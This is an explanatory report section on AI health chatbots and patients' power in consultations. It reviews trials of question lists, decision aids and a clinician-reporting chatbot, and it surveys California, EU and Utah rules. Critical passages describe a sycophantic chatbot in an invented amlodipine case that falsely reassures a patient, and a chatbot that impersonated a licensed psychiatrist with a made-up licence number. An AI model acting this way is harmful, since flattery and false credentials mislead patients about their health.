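A notice can also make patients feel that they have a choice when they don't. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026) randomly assigned 120 patients awaiting surgery in Turkey to one of two short talks with a nurse. One explained that AI may support staff but does not replace them, and that the care team remains responsible. The other covered routine preparation. Patients who heard about AI felt more in control (25.8 against 22.6 on the researchers' scale) and less anxious, although the hospital used no AI in anyone's care and neither talk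 gave them new options.

The nurses and patients knew which talk was which, and patients answered the questions immediately afterwards, which probably inflated the difference. Control in this study also meant understanding what is going on and being able to ask questions, not control over the surgery. Even so, the result shows why a hospital can't rely on surveys of patients' sense of control. It would learn more by counting how many patients decline the AI and checking whether those patients wait longer or receive worse care.

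## What chatbot design and regulation can do about the imbalance

Long before chatbots, researchers tried to help patients in consultations with simple tools, mostly on paper. A question prompt list is a sheet of questions that patients read beforehand, mark or add to, and take into the appointment. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or web page about one choice, such as whether to have a knee replaced. Many randomised trials have tested both, and their results suggest what a chatbot should do to prepare patients.

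### What question lists and decision aids achieved

The main review of question lists is Cochrane's *Interventions before healthcare consultations for helping patients get the information they require* (2007). Cochrane is an international network that pools the results of medical trials. The review covers 33 trials, mainly American, with 8,244 patients. Some patients received a written list, and others had a coach who helped them think of questions. Both groups asked slightly more questions than other patients, and satisfaction rose very slightly on average. The estimated effect on patients' knowledge was negative, but too imprecise to show whether they learned more or less.

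A question list doesn't assure patients that the doctor wants to hear their questions, which may be part of the problem. *Question prompt lists in health consultations* (Sansoni, Grootemaat and Duncan, 2015) reviewed 42 studies and found some evidence that patients ask more when the physician endorses the list. This makes sense if patients keep quiet partly because they fear seeming difficult.

Decision aids achieve more. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), the latest Cochrane review of these aids, pooled 209 trials with 107,698 participants. People given a decision aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge than those who had usual care, and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician, so if 30 in every 100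 patients would normally do that, about 22 would with an aid. They were probably more likely to choose an option that matched what they cared about, and they regretted their decisions about as often as patients who had usual care.

The shift away from passivity is encouraging because it shows that an informational tool can change who decides. But a clinic that hands out a decision aid also tells patients that there is a decision to make and that their opinion counts. If the warehouse worker finds a chatbot alone, the surgeon has not invited them to take part in the decision.

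According to Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, an aid should state the decision, give the benefits and harms of each option, and help people work out what matters most to them. The options can include changing nothing. A chatbot could take the worker through surgery, exercises and waiting in the same way. Ideally it would do this some days before the appointment, because question lists made consultations slightly longer when patients got them just beforehand but not when they got them earlier.

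Chatbots may not match the results that Stacey and colleagues found for decision aids. Experts write decision aids and can check every sentence, while a chatbot writes a new answer each time. The review's search also ended in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A hospital could reduce the risk by having its chatbot explain an existing decision aid instead of writing its own.

### A chatbot that reports to the specialist

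Question lists and decision aids leave it to patients to speak up. Tao, Zhou and colleagues built a chatbot that passes on what patients say, and tested it in a trial at two hospitals in western China (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026). The chatbot questioned patients for about three and a half minutes before they saw a specialist. It then wrote a report with the patient's history, suggested tests and one to three possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each. The specialist read the report on the patient's phone before they spoke.

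The researchers randomly assigned patients to use the chatbot alone, to use it with staff help, or to see the specialist without it. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 fields. Patients who had help from staff did about as well as those who used the chatbot alone, so the table omits them.

| Average | No chatbot | Chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time the doctor spent reading the report | 4 seconds | 15 seconds |
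| Length of the consultation | 4.4 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Doctor's rating of the report's value for coordinating care (1 to 5) | 1.73 | 3.69 |
| Patient's rating of how easy it was to communicate (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.99 |
| Patient's rating of the doctor's attentiveness (1 to 5) | 3.36 | 3.87 |
| Patient's satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.99 |

The rise in coordination is the least meaningful result, despite looking the most impressive, because the report for patients without the chatbot contained only their age and sex. Almost any medical history would have been more useful. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have raised their ratings. The shorter consultations are firmer evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion.

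Patients found doctors more attentive even though consultations were more than a minute shorter. Perhaps the doctors already knew why the patient had come and could spend the time on the problem. However, the hospitals seem to have used the time saved to see more people. Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it. The researchers matched the two groups of doctors but did not assign them at random, so the chatbot may not explain the whole difference. Seeing more patients improves access, but it does not give each patient more time to disagree with the doctor.

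Tao and colleagues found no sign that specialists simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions. Software could not reliably distinguish the notes specialists wrote after reading the chatbot's reports from their other notes. That test might miss a modest change in prescribing, and many notes were incomplete.

The researchers also trained the model further on 515 recordings of ordinary primary care consultations in China. In tests with 300 simulated patients, this training made the model worse. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases, failed to suggest tests in 39%, and copied the clinicians' unfriendly tone. Developers should therefore be careful about training a chatbot on hurried doctors' consultations if they want it to treat patients better than those doctors do.

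### Reporting to the clinician or serving only the patient

The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' trial served only the patient, and patients with access to it were, if anything, less satisfied with their appointments. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the better ratings in Tao and colleagues' trial. The design may explain the difference, because a patient whose chatbot has briefed the doctor doesn't have to struggle for a chance to speak. But the trials also used different hospitals and surveys, and few patients in Chen and colleagues' trial answered the survey.

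A chatbot that reports to the clinician helps the patient disclose information, as long as the patient is willing to be frank. It gives the patient little new authority, because the clinician decides what to do with the report. A chatbot that serves only the patient can offer a second opinion, but the clinician learns nothing from it unless the patient mentions it.

One compromise is to send the doctor a summary only if the patient approves it. Quan and colleagues propose something similar for therapy.

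### Three replies to one patient

An invented case illustrates how much chatbot design matters. A 58-year-old school cook takes amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug. Her ankles swell so badly by the afternoon that she stops taking it. Three weeks later, she still hasn't told her doctor, and she has an appointment on Thursday. If her blood pressure is high and the doctor thinks she is taking the tablets, the doctor may well raise the dose or add a second drug. On Monday night, she tells a chatbot that she has stopped the tablets, feels fine and doesn't want a lecture.

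A chatbot that only defers to the doctor would tell the cook that it cannot advise on prescription drugs and that she should take hers as instructed. Naheed Ali, a physician in Florida, gives similar advice in Tanatarova's guide, telling readers never to change or stop a medicine on a chatbot's advice without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor. The rule is sensible, but the cook has already broken it. She wouldn't learn why her ankles swelled or that she could try something else, and the reply would be close to the lecture she wanted to avoid.

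A chatbot that only agrees with her would tell her that she knows her own body, that swollen ankles are a good reason to stop the tablets, and that feeling fine means her blood pressure is probably under control. The last point is wrong, because high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. She would feel supported and see even less reason to mention the tablets on Thursday.

A chatbot that helps her raise the matter would first ask about chest pain, breathlessness, severe headaches and any recent blood pressure readings, in case she needs care before Thursday. It would explain that amlodipine often causes swollen ankles, that untreated high blood pressure can do damage without symptoms, and that doctors can often change the dose or the drug. It would suggest calling a pharmacist or the clinic the next day. It would also offer her a sentence to say or send, which she could reword, rehearse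 or delete: "I stopped the amlodipine three weeks ago because my ankles swelled, and I'd like to know what else I could take."

| The chatbot | Knowledge | Disclosure | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only defers to the doctor | She learns little, and the doctor still thinks she takes the drug | She has told the chatbot, and probably nobody else | It stays with the doctor, who may act on a mistake |
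| Only agrees with the patient | She gains a false belief, and the doctor learns nothing | She has less reason to tell the doctor | It passes to the chatbot, though she feels she has decided for herself |
| Helps the patient raise the matter | She learns about the side effect and the alternatives, and the doctor can learn that she stopped | It reaches the doctor if she chooses | The doctor still prescribes, but she helps to set the agenda |

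The helpful reply also steers her, since it assumes that telling the doctor is a good idea. That is fair for a blood pressure drug, but she may have reasons not to tell the doctor that she hasn't shared. The chatbot should explain the risk of saying nothing and then leave the choice to her.

A chatbot can't control how the doctor reacts, either. If the doctor scolds the patient, she may hide the next problem too. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship* describes how Douglas Spotts, a family physician in Pennsylvania, makes such conversations easier. He asks patients what they have looked up online and what they have heard from influencers or AI, and lets them know it's fine to gather information. Asking takes a few seconds and doesn't depend on any software.

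### Rules about notice and titles

Lawmakers have so far paid more attention to what chatbots call themselves than to how they reply. The California Legislature has passed two relevant laws, *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) and *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a more ambitious draft in November 2026, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes in detail. The European Union's AI Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

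| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | In force since January 2025 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices | AI notice and a route to a human in clinical messages |
| California, AB 489 | In force since January 2026 | Developers and operators of AI | No suggestion that a licensed professional is providing the care |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Developers and operators of AI | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking its output |
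| Utah draft | Proposed for the 2027 session | Hospitals, clinicians, developers and others who control the AI | Notice, review by a clinician, and liability |

AB 3030 requires care providers to disclose when generative AI wrote a message about a patient's health. The notice must appear at the start of a letter, stay visible throughout an online chat, and play at the beginning and end of an automated phone call. Each message must also explain how to reach a human. Messages about bills and appointments are exempt, as are messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed. A doctor can therefore review an AI's draft, send it unchanged and let the patient believe that the doctor wrote it.

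The most useful part of the law for patients may be the route to a human. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities* expects this to help people avoid "doom loops". It gives patients slightly more control over the conversation, because they can switch from a machine to a person. The law does not change the clinician's control over access to treatment, and it does not cover consumer chatbots that patients use independently.

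AB 489 does apply to consumer chatbots. It forbids AI systems and their advertising from using words that imply a licensed professional is giving the advice, and each use counts as a separate violation. The professional licensing boards enforce it and can ask a court for an injunction. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* reports that Pennsylvania took action against Character.AI over a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and invented a licence number.

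Such a claim gives people a false reason to defer to a chatbot, because they trust medical licences. AB 489 removes that one reason, but it doesn't address bad advice from a chatbot that is openly identified as one. The cook's agreeable chatbot would comply with the law as long as it wasn't presented as a doctor. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* also lists "clinical terminology" among the things that could mislead consumers. If boards applied this too broadly, developers might avoid the medical terms that help patients describe their symptoms to a doctor.

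Europe's transparency rules are broader but impose few requirements specific to health chatbots. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that Article 50 covers AI that interacts directly with people and AI that generates content. Developers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This helps patients who might mistake a hospital's chatbot for a nurse, but people who open ChatGPT already know it is AI. Developers must also mark generated content so that software can detect it. Generative systems that were on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me*.

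Only certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest must carry a visible label, so a private message that AI drafts for a doctor does not seem to need one. Article 50 therefore gives patients some knowledge about the source of advice, but does not change the quality of that advice or the clinician's control over treatment. Stricter duties will apply to AI in medical devices, but Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that this year's amendments moved their start date to 2 August 2028. Even then, general chatbots may not be covered by these duties, because EU law treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

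### Utah's proposal on liability

Utah's draft goes further by addressing who is liable for harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* says the aim is a rule that "puts responsibility where the real decision was made". According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft distinguishes systems that only assist a clinician from systems that act before a clinician has reviewed the case. Anyone who controls the second kind, including its developer, would count as a healthcare provider and could be sued for malpractice. An injured patient could recover full damages from any one of these parties.

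This would give some developers duties much closer to a clinician's than the product liability claims in the lawsuits against OpenAI would. It still would not require a doctor's loyalty, since a company can meet a standard of competent care while earning money from advertising. Much would depend on whether a general chatbot that tells users what illness they have counts as diagnosing them.

Under the draft, an output counts as reviewed only if a clinician has looked at that specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, with the power to change or reject it. Checking a sample is not enough, and neither is review by someone with too many outputs or too little time. Robert Shpiner's suggestion that staff read a practice's chatbot conversations within a day or so would not qualify, because the patient would already have the advice. A late check could still catch a dangerous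 answer, but it would be wrong to tell patients that a doctor had approved advice nobody had yet read.

The law would presume that clinicians who acted on a wrong AI output had met the standard of care, provided that nothing the system showed them could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer would have to prove that a reasonable clinician would have noticed the error, which puts the burden on the side that knows less. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

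Tanatarova reports that the draft would also require notice to patients when certain AI systems are used. Hospitals could not make anyone use an AI tool "as a condition of licensure, participation, payment, coverage, or employment". If that includes patients, this is the only provision in the four sets of rules that clearly makes it easier for them to refuse an AI tool.

A 2025 Utah law, H.B. 452, addresses companies' power over what users tell mental health chatbots by strengthening protections around personal data and targeted advertising. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its work informed the law. A worker who asks a chatbot about back pain would benefit from similar protection, but the law covers mental health chatbots.

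### When AI controls access to treatment

Notices and titles do not change the clinician's control of prescriptions, but Utah is testing a way to loosen it. In a pilot with the company Doctronic, AI helps renew existing prescriptions for patients who may struggle to see a clinician. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a licensed practitioner still authorises every request in the current phase. In April, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot because it thinks renewals require a new clinical assessment.

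The *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) from Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, makes the same objection, citing new side effects as one reason. For the cook with swollen ankles, a system that renewed her amlodipine without asking whether she was taking it would save an appointment and hide the problem for longer. But a busy clinic can also renew a prescription without asking, so the better comparison is between an automated renewal with good questions and the renewal patients get now.

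### Objections to heavier rules

Patients can easily mistake an AI-written message for one from their doctor, as Cavalier and colleagues' experiment suggests. This risk, which an MRI scanner does not pose, is one reason to require notices for generative AI in particular. Some critics think such notices single out AI unfairly. In *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals*, a commentary on an earlier Utah law, the law firm McDermott Will & Emery points out that clinicians do not routinely disclose all the technology they use, and sees no clear reason to treat generative AI differently from an MRI.

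A more serious objection is that regulation could reduce access to advice. In *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), Omaar argues that avoiding AI does not make it safe, and recommends regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try a product under supervision with temporary relief from some rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that people were using chatbots for mental health support "at hours and at a price no clinic can match". If developers responded to liability by refusing medical questions, people without a doctor might lose their only source of personal advice, while others would lose a convenience. The rules also differ between states. Tanner reports that legislators introduced more than 280 health AI bills in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law by the end of July.

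The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a proposal for model legislation, suggests that professionals want restrictions to protect their "turf". Licensing boards may have a conflict of interest when they regulate a competitor to their members. The proposal would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do in medicine. This would block necessary rules as well as self-serving ones, and the companies selling the systems have at least as much at stake as doctors do.

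Heavier liability could also make advice more defensive. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers already steer chatbots towards recommending tests because tests carry little legal risk. If so, the threat of malpractice claims could push developers further in that direction.

Doctors may feel the same pressure. *Nonalgorithmic* describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults judged an imaginary radiologist who had missed a bleed on the brain. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient who sued, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to follow an AI's warning even when it seems mistaken. But when participants learned that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell to 48.8%.

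That suggests a rule that would let patients keep their access to chatbots. Regulators could have outsiders test health chatbots in realistic conversations and publish how often each one misses an emergency and how often it raises a false alarm. A chatbot that protected its developer by sending everyone for a scan would have a high false-alarm rate. A doctor who refused the worker an unnecessary scan could cite the same figures, though it would take another experiment to find out whether jurors treat a chatbot's advice like a warning on a radiologist's screen.
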